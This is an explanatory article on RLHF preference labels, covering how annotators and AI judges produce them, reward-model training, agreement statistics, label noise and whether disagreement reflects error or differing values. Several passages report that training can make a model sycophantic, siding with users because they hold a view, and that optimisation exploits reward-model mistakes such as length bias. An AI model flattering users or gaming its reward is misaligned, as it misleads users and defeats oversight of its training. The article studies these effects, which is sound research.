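# Human preference labels and AI feedback in RLHF: reproducibility, auditing and governance

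## How preference labels are collected and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that a second model, fitted to human judgements, scores highly. These judgements are collected as preference labels, each of which records that somebody judged one response to a prompt better than another, and sometimes also by how much or why. Researchers first used the method on control problems and Atari games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the method's appeal to goals that are hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a kind reply, but most people can say which of two replies is kinder.

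A chatbot's tone and part of what it will agree to do depend on many thousands of small choices. Paid annotators and users make some of these choices, and AI models make a growing share of the rest. People who talk to the chatbot don't see the choices and usually don't see the instructions behind them. How far anyone could repeat or check the choices depends on how the labels are produced.

### One label from prompt to chatbot

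*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), discusses a real preference label from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, gave only the name Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 replied that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record whether this was because of the correct name, the fuller sentence, or the advice to check.

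PRISM's two responses came from different models. A developer training a chatbot usually prefers to sample both responses from a recent version of that chatbot, because each model has its own habits of phrasing and learns most from labels that cover them. In the book's chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert says that this practice matters for good results but that developers have documented it poorly.

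An annotator then sees the prompt and both responses and marks a choice. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used eight points and no tie, so that every annotator had to favor one response. Most developers later discard the strength of the choice and keep only which response won, so slight and strong preferences for the same response are recorded identically.

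Annotators follow written guidelines on how to judge. When a developer buys labels from a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages annotators), the two first agree on these guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The labels then arrive in weekly batches. In his example of a contract worth about $500,000, delivery takes six weeks, and the buyer discards a larger share of the early batches for poor quality while both sides are still working out what they want. A buyer can also send the same comparison to several annotators and measure how often they agree. The finished dataset contains only the labels that pass these checks, so it reflects the buyer's idea of quality as well as the annotators' judgement.

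Next the developer trains a reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a numerical score. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number. The link between scores and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ converts any difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that the Ramaphosa answer would win 73% of such comparisons. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer and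 1.31 if the annotator chose the Zuma answer. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty over the whole dataset.

Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, so a score means nothing on its own. The formula also has a single r, with no term for who was judging. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert lists what this one number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, format, the annotator's culture and any influence the interface had on their choice.

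In the last step, the chatbot writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Without a constraint, this process tends to favour responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty, τ × KL, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and τ sets the penalty's weight. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method later developers followed, the reward model's comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts and the reinforcement learning used about 31,000.

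Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It scores each response by dividing the probability the chatbot now gives it by the probability the starting model gave it, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by a constant. Training adjusts the chatbot itself so that this score is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

### Who supplies the labels

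Preference labels have traditionally come from contractors hired through data vendors, and large developers still use them. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection" and safety testing. The card's paragraph on these workers mentions fair pay and wellness standards but doesn't give the number of workers or the guidelines they follow. Developers can also hire annotators directly or ask their own experts to label, which leaves fewer intermediaries between the people who write the guidelines and those who apply them.

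Users supply labels too, often without thinking of it as labelling. ChatGPT has at times shown a user two answers side by side and asked for a choice, and many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare the responses of two anonymous models and may declare a tie. Such votes may be used only to evaluate models, but some are also used in training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on an NVIDIA model, lists a subset of a collection of about 140,000 Arena votes among the model's RLHF data, alongside NVIDIA's own HelpSteer3 labels and a synthetic safety set. The reward model receives votes from Arena visitors and labels from contracted annotators as the same kind of record, although the two groups had different reasons for choosing and worked under different instructions or none.

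The remaining source is the AI judge, a language model that reads the prompt and both responses, often with a list of written principles, and picks the better one. AI judges have spread largely because their labels cost less. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a capable model costs less than a cent. The largest developers have not published how they divide the work between people and AI judges.

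### What preference labels still do in 2026

Developers now use two other kinds of reward alongside preference labels. Where an answer is right or wrong, as in mathematics or programming, a program can compare it with a known solution or run tests on it. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are checklists of criteria often written for one prompt. An AI judge marks the response on each criterion, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that these marks are combined into a single reward, which depends strongly on the judge. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on one or both of these rewards is a standard stage of post-training.

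Preference labels are now used mostly for conversation, where quality is hard to define in advance. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained the Super model. In one stage, either an automatic checker or a reward model scores each sample. NVIDIA then trains several specialised copies of the model and transfers their skills into one. The copy for chat, which the report calls the alignment teacher, learns mainly through RLHF, using some newly collected preference data. It accounts for 20% of the prompts in the first round of transfer and 30% in the second, which focuses on chat quality.

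Preference labels and rubrics are also less distinct than their names suggest. The alignment teacher's reward is an average of scores on separate rubrics. A reward model produces these scores by comparing each response with a fixed answer from another company's model. *C2* (2026) instead uses plain chosen-and-rejected pairs to train one model that writes rubrics and another that applies them and can reject any it classifies as untrustworthy. An error in the pairs can therefore affect a chatbot through rubrics that appear independent of them.

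Some datasets described as preference data include pairs that no person or AI judge has compared. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, presents preference training as a way to improve reasoning. The developers build pairs with a clear gap in quality between the two responses, on the theory that the size of the gap matters more for training than the quality of either response. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes what the model's DPO data contains. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, so the label depends only on which model wrote each response. A GPT judge labelled another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more cover longer conversations. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes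 another model trained on a dataset from the Olmo 3 project that was built by pairing a stronger model's responses with a weaker model's.

### Agreement and reproducibility

The simplest measure of whether labels are stable is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who pick at random between two responses will still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

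κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 73% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, meaning the annotators achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement is higher when annotators share a bias towards one position. If both pick the response on the left 80% of the time regardless of content, they will agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items, and 73% observed agreement gives a κ of only 0.16.

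The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a good deal of disagreement between annotators even if the reward model is exactly right. In the worked example, the Ramaphosa answer wins 73% of comparisons, so two annotators who independently follow those odds will agree on that pair only 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. The formula doesn't show whether the other 39% comes from carelessness, a close call or a real difference in what people want.

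"Reproducible" can mean several things here, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A team may rerun the training on the same labels to see whether it gets the same chatbot. This tests the code, the hardware and the effect of the random seed, which matters enough that Lambert recommends training with several seeds to get the best result. It does not test the labels, because any errors in them carry over to the second run.

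A team may instead ask the same people to label the same items again, which measures test-retest consistency and shows whether their judgements change. Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the interface frames the choice, which makes it awkward to collect a label once and train on it for months. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will score perfectly on this test, so consistency doesn't prove that the labels are good.

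The most demanding test is to collect the labels again from new people under the same guidelines. If the new labels matched the old ones, that would suggest that the labels depend more on the responses and the guidelines than on who was hired. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the new annotators may differ in background or training, or the original ones may have been careless. Outsiders can rarely run this test. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human labels.

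### Auditing and governance

Auditing preference labels means finding out what they reward and how they were produced. An auditor might count how often the longer response won, and trace who chose it, under which guidelines, and what the buyer discarded. Reading the labels one by one is not enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that data on neutral subjects was enough to transfer sycophantic agreement (siding with the user's view because the user holds it). In that study of Olmo 3's data, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

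Governance concerns who sets the rules for labelling, who can check whether annotators and AI judges followed them, and who answers for errors. No one party holds much of the responsibility, since the developer approves the guidelines, the vendor picks the annotators, and an engineer decides which batches to keep. Little of this process is public. OpenAI published its labelling instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them; the copy now available is one Lambert recovered and posted on his own site. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing the labels. Outsiders can read a company's published account of how its chatbot should behave, and can question the finished chatbot, but they cannot see the labels that are supposed to make it behave that way.

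## The view that labels are noisy but repeatable

On the simplest account of annotator disagreement, most pairs contain a response that competent annotators would recognise as better, and a label for the other response is a mistake. The annotator may have misread the prompt, missed a factual error or rushed to finish a batch. Such mistakes partly cancel out across annotators, so a second team following the same guidelines should produce much the same dataset.

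Suppose each annotator gives the shared answer with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three then gives it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.84, this cancelling of errors raises the chance of getting the shared answer from 84% with a single label to 93% with a majority of three and 97% with a majority of five.

Developers rarely pay for five labels on every pair, and on this view they don't need to. A reward model fits one scoring function to tens of thousands of pairs, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a mistaken one. Developers can also make each label more likely to be correct by screening and training annotators, or filter out labels that look wrong.

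Early RLHF results support this view. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, using labels on which annotators agreed only 72% of the time. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Despite the annotators' disagreement, training on their labels improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did.

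### How developers chose and checked annotators

An earlier OpenAI project showed that annotators' judgments can differ from researchers' when the annotators aren't closely supervised. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of several summaries, and their choice matched an author's 38% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with later ones, because chance agreement is lower when there are more than two options. Stiennon and colleagues still took the project as a warning, because its models wrote summaries that the annotators liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

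The researchers' own procedure was much stricter. They compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few annotators and then drafted instructions. New annotators went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so that the team could measure agreement throughout the work. The team also ran a chat room and office hours, and fired the lowest performers.

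The paper defines the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", so the shared answer in this project was the researchers' answer. On one subset, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4). These figures exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent, so they somewhat overstate agreement. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. The 95% figure is good evidence for the error view, although people who discuss a choice may also defer to each other.

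OpenAI used a similar process for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and that these contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5). A separate group, hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time (± 1.3). Screening therefore shows no sign of having raised agreement, though the unscreened group may have judged easier pairs.

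Screening did no better in *HREF* (2024), which evaluates how well models follow instructions. Candidates had degrees and approval ratings above 99% on the recruitment site Prolific, and had to label at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. The 16 people hired still averaged only 67% agreement, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types. A test of easy pairs removes careless annotators, but it can't show how people will judge close pairs.

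Anthropic took the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It largely let crowdworkers apply their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. It selected them mainly for the quality and variety of the conversations they wrote, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter anyone out for disagreeing. The researchers later found that they and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Anthropic chose this approach because it thought human feedback was most useful for intuitions that are easy to express but hard to write down as rules. Detailed guidelines would have replaced some of those intuitions with the company's own.

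### What 73% agreement can mean

Two very different datasets can both produce agreement of around 73%. In an "error" dataset, every pair has a shared answer and each annotator gives it 84% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. In a "coin-flip" dataset, 46% of pairs are so clear that everyone chooses the same response, and on the other 54% each annotator chooses at random. Two annotators agree on all the clear pairs and half the others, or 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73%.

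Suppose that five new annotators label every pair, another five do the same, and we compare the two majority labels. In the error dataset, each majority is right 97% of the time, so the two match on 0.97² + 0.03² = 94% of pairs. In the coin-flip dataset, they match on only 73%, and collecting five times as many labels doesn't raise agreement because the majority of five coin tosses is still a coin toss.

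| | Error dataset | Coin-flip dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 73% | 73% |
| Five annotators split 5–0 | 42% | 49% |
| Five annotators split 4–1 | 40% | 17% |
| Five annotators split 3–2 | 18% | 34% |
| Two majorities of five match | 94% | 73% |

Collecting the labels a second time can therefore separate error from the absence of a shared answer, which a single agreement figure can't do. The middle rows of the table can be used for a cheaper test. A developer that collected five labels for each pair and kept them all could look at how often the vote splits 4–1.

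In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, single labels matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the most common of three labels matched it 77% of the time. If all the disagreement were independent error, and researchers were as error-prone as annotators, the second figure should have been about 78%. If it all came from comparisons on which everyone chose at random, the figure should have stayed at 72%. This suggests that most of the disagreement was error, but the paper gives no margin of error for this comparison, and its margins for similar figures are two to four points. The researchers had trained these annotators to share their judgement, so the result may not apply to annotators who follow their own intuitions.

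A successful repeat would show that a stable majority exists, but the dissenters may have different values rather than be mistaken. All the numbers in the error column would stay the same if, in every pair, 84% of people preferred one response and the other 16% sincerely preferred the other. The model also assumes that an annotator's mistakes have no common direction, whereas Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report inconsistency that is systematic and directionally biased.

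Mistakes that most annotators share are the most serious problem for majority voting, because adding labels then makes the result more repeatable but also more often wrong. Suppose a short response is better, but 60% of annotators prefer a longer one because of its length. A majority vote of five annotators will choose the longer response 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 will do so 85% of the time.

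### Filtering and the HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the best public example of repeated labelling and filtering. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which covers the 2024 release, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators judge most pairs on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises a disagreement between −3 and +3 far more than one between −1 and +1.

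The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489. The team then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three still spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, raised it further to 0.878.

The filtering removed real disagreement, some of it probably error, but it would also raise agreement among random labels. When annotators choose between two responses, at least three of any five votes must go to the same response, so keeping the three closest votes produces perfect agreement even if all five annotators chose at random. The effect is weaker but still present on HelpSteer's six-point scale. The unfiltered figure, 0.489, is therefore more useful for predicting what new annotators would say.

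*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach on a larger scale, with 40,476 samples and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed experience as software engineers. All annotators had to justify each choice in a sentence or two and could not use language models to help. Kappa was 0.890, again after filtering.

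The resulting labels are useful, even if one doubts the reliability statistics. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the English part of the data raised a Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. However, the labels may depend on the vendor that collected them. Scale AI supplied the English and code labels, which cluster around "better" in either direction, while another vendor, Translated, supplied the multilingual labels, which cluster around a tie. The paper suggests that Scale may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If the vendor is the reason, a new vendor could produce different labels under almost the same guidelines.

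In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether strong judgements are more repeatable than weak ones. They took HelpSteer3 pairs with at least three judgements, withheld one annotator's judgement and compared it with the rest, including only cases where the remaining annotators all favoured the same response. When those annotators' average preference was weak, the withheld annotator agreed 96.35% of the time. When it was medium or strong, the withheld annotator agreed in all 3,929 cases.

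The 100% looks like an effect of the HelpSteer3 filter. The test used just under three judgements per pair, which suggests that these are the three that survived filtering. If two of them are +2, a third of −1 would make the spread three points, and the filter would already have dropped the pair. A contrary judgement could survive only if both the others were as weak as +1. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their result does not imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3. They show that strength is informative within the filtered data, but the unfiltered votes would be a much harder test.

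Researchers also disagree about whether filtering produces better reward models. Stiennon and colleagues found that it generally hurt. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep, and dropping the annotators who agreed least didn't help. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained an initial reward model, scored every pair with it, and kept the pairs whose two scores differed widely. Reward models trained on this smaller set were better calibrated, and the chatbots trained with them performed better.

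Lin and colleagues also calculated how many labels a developer would need to estimate the true split on a contested pair. When 30% to 70% of people favour one response, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the split and the confidence required. Three to five labels can identify a lopsided majority but provide little information about a close one.

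### Reward models trained on flipped labels

If labels contain a lot of error, it matters how much a reward model can tolerate. Researchers usually test this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of training pairs. When a share ε of labels is flipped, a response that used to win with probability P now wins with probability P′, where

P′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(P − 0.5)

As long as the flip probability ε is below one half, the better response still wins more often than it loses, but by a smaller margin. At ε = 0.3, a response that would have won 90% of the time wins 66%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. Random flips should therefore leave the ranking of responses mostly intact but make the reward model less confident.

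Experiments fit this prediction well. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. For a model with a peak accuracy of 70%, guessing would give 71% of that peak.

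*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly swapping 10% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved once swaps reached 16% for one model and 33% for a larger one. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so a developer who checks only accuracy could overlook a much weaker training signal.

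More data can make up for some of the noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels, and the reward models still improved with scale along the predicted curve, although the fit was a little looser. The paper suggests that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out. For trained chatbots, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by fewer than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.

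Label errors do more harm in some other settings. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which covers reinforcement learning from preferences more broadly, cites work in which 10% label error was enough to degrade performance significantly. The paper puts realistic disagreement among human annotators at around 25%.

All these results concern errors that are mostly unrelated to the content of the responses. Random flips favour no particular feature, so over many pairs they give the reward model no false rule to learn. But if annotators make the same mistake whenever one response is longer, the reward model can learn that simple false rule very well.

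*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset with labels flipped either at random or depending on response length. It tested standard DPO and Dr. DPO, a variant introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) to handle noisy labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
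|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

Flipping 10% of the labels based on length harmed DPO more than flipping 40% at random. Dr. DPO held up much better with 10% length-based flips, but at 20% it did worse than chance. The 0% column also contains errors because it uses the crowdworkers' unaltered labels.

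Some systematic errors are less harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded labels and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better response. Accuracy was 0.843 without added noise and 0.757 when half the labels were random. It never fell below 0.808 under what the paper calls systematic shift noise. This may be because a shift in how people use a rating scale does not train the model to score any particular kind of response higher.

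Real label errors are unlikely to be uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they depend on the item, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. HelpSteer3 also shows that high agreement does not prevent a bias towards length. Its English reward model picked the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was wordier. The multilingual reward model's accuracy dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%, even though its labels had the lower kappa. Both started from the same Llama model, so the difference probably comes from the response pairs and their labels.

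### Attempts to repeat published work

Published reproductions of RLHF mostly test the training software. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work with Pythia, a different family of models, and documented the many small choices needed to make the training succeed. The team trained on comparison labels that OpenAI had already released, and its success shows that the training method works outside OpenAI.

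Evaluation can be hard to repeat even when the reward model and the labels are both fixed. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, reports that a user measured how often one reward model agreed with the labels in one dataset and got 0.429, 0.476 or 0.480, depending only on whether the software processed one, two or three examples at a time. An investigation found wrongly formatted prompts, software that cut off the ends of texts, and a type of model that gave five identical inputs scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. After repairs, the results varied much less, but the article concludes that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable in most results of this kind. A difference of one or two points between reward models may therefore not come from their training labels.

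No published study appears to have had new annotators relabel an existing preference dataset under the same guidelines and compared the two sets of labels. InstructGPT's unscreened group comes close, but the 77.3% is their agreement with each other, not with the original annotators. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by repeatedly asking annotators to compare summaries from the same two sources, and the overall preference stayed fairly constant. That is encouraging, but the average can stay stable even when many answers on individual pairs change. Lambert still lists it as an open question whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or signal.

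An adequate test would need only 2,000 labels, from two panels of five annotators who each label the same 200 pairs. The standard error on the rate at which the two panels' majority labels agree would be about three percentage points at most, easily small enough to distinguish 94% agreement from 73%. At one to ten dollars a label, the test would cost $2,000 to $20,000, a small addition to a $500,000 labelling contract.

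## The view that disagreement reflects different values

Some people prefer short answers and others prefer thorough ones, so they will choose different labels however carefully they work. On this view, the majority label depends largely on whom the developer hired, and collecting labels again from similar people repeats the effect of that choice.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Suppose the annotators come from two groups, and 80% of group A but only 30% of group B prefer the short response. If group A makes up a share s of the annotators, the short response gets 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) of the votes.

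| Group A's share of annotators | Votes for the short response | Majority label | Score difference, short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | Short | +0.62 |
| 50% | 55% | Short | +0.20 |
| 40% | 50% | Tie | 0 |
| 30% | 45% | Long | −0.20 |

The majority label reverses once group A falls below 40%, although nobody has changed their mind and the guidelines are the same. The last column shows the difference in scores that a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn from these votes. In the bottom row, the chatbot would learn to write longer responses for everyone, including the 45% who wanted short ones.

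### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and its annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers used the difference between the two scores as a measure of preference, and they included the pairs that NVIDIA had dropped for high disagreement. The creators of both datasets had published only combined labels, but they helped the team release the individual ones.

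The researchers called a pair "diverging" if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Under a stricter definition, which required significant preferences on both sides, the shares were 11% and 15%. So fewer than a third of MultiPref's diverging pairs involved a sharp conflict, compared with more than 60% of HelpSteer2's.

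The team developed ten categories of cause from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
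| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one prompt with several valid readings, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one response, the chatbot describes itself as a robust server, while in the other it displays a command prompt and waits. The chatbot made the errors in the last row, and annotators may overlook them or weigh them differently.

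*Diverging Preferences* reports that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and concludes that most come from individual preference rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because the researchers worked out what could explain each disagreement using a taxonomy that has no category for inattention. Most pairs differ at least a little in length or format, so if an annotator clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair, the disagreement would probably count as one about length. The researchers' own classifications agreed with a κ of only 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Most of these causes are also too minor to call "values", since the largest category in both datasets is how long an answer should be.

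Whatever the cause of disagreement, a reward model should ideally give similar scores to two responses that divide annotators. The team trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores and tested it on 500 new pairs. The gap between the two predicted scores averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, it averaged 1.34, much closer to the figure for agreement. Training on every annotator's label separately did not solve the problem. An AI judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed.

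### The same people in two formats

If two annotators disagree because they want different things, they should disagree about the same items each time they see them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came close to testing this. They recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions. Two students judged each item in two formats at different times. In one, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they compared the two responses and said how large the difference was.

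Agreement on which response was better was similar in the two formats (κ was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons), so the study does not support the common claim that comparisons are more reliable. But the disagreements fell on mostly different items. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart. The sets of ambiguous items in the two formats had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format also correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other.

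Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions. That doesn't quite follow, because two people who answer at random on a five-point scale will be three or more points apart only 24% of the time. Even if all the strong disagreement came from one fixed set of items on which the students were guessing, the overlap would be only about 0.24.

The low overlap is harder to reconcile with stable values. The same two students judged each item in both formats, so students with stable, opposing preferences should have disagreed both times. Yet individual students gave the same answer (first response, second response or neither) in both formats on only 60% of items. The change of format may explain some of this, since a response can seem thorough on its own but long-winded beside a shorter one.

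The study also compared the students with eight language models of up to 8 billion parameters, by checking which response each model assigned a higher probability. Most pairs of models agreed with a κ above 0.8, and the lowest figure was 0.75, compared with 0.43 for the students on the comparable measure. But the models' agreement with each other did not indicate which items people would dispute, since the items that divided the models had an overlap below 0.07 with those that divided the students. When the researchers asked four of the models directly for labels, the best three had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.25 with the students' labels. These results may not apply to current AI judges, which are far stronger than the models tested, and in the probability test larger models agreed better with people.

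### PRISM and Community Alignment

Most preference datasets don't record who gave each label, so nobody can check whether annotators from different backgrounds chose differently. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the site Prolific. The team matched its UK and US samples to census data on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 separate national studies elsewhere so that no region would dominate. The sample still leans white, Western and educated.

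Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The team gave them no guidelines on what made a response good.

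In the survey, most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether a chatbot's values mattered, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Participants' survey answers were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices. Other researchers have since re-analysed PRISM for self-contradiction. PRISM also has only one participant per prompt, so it contains no cases of two people disagreeing about the same pair.

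A larger project at Meta, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), addresses this. It began with a survey of 15,000 people, split equally between nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and chose among four responses to each. One response was a model's default, and the researchers had picked the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. Most prompts used one of two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious to secular and rational, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

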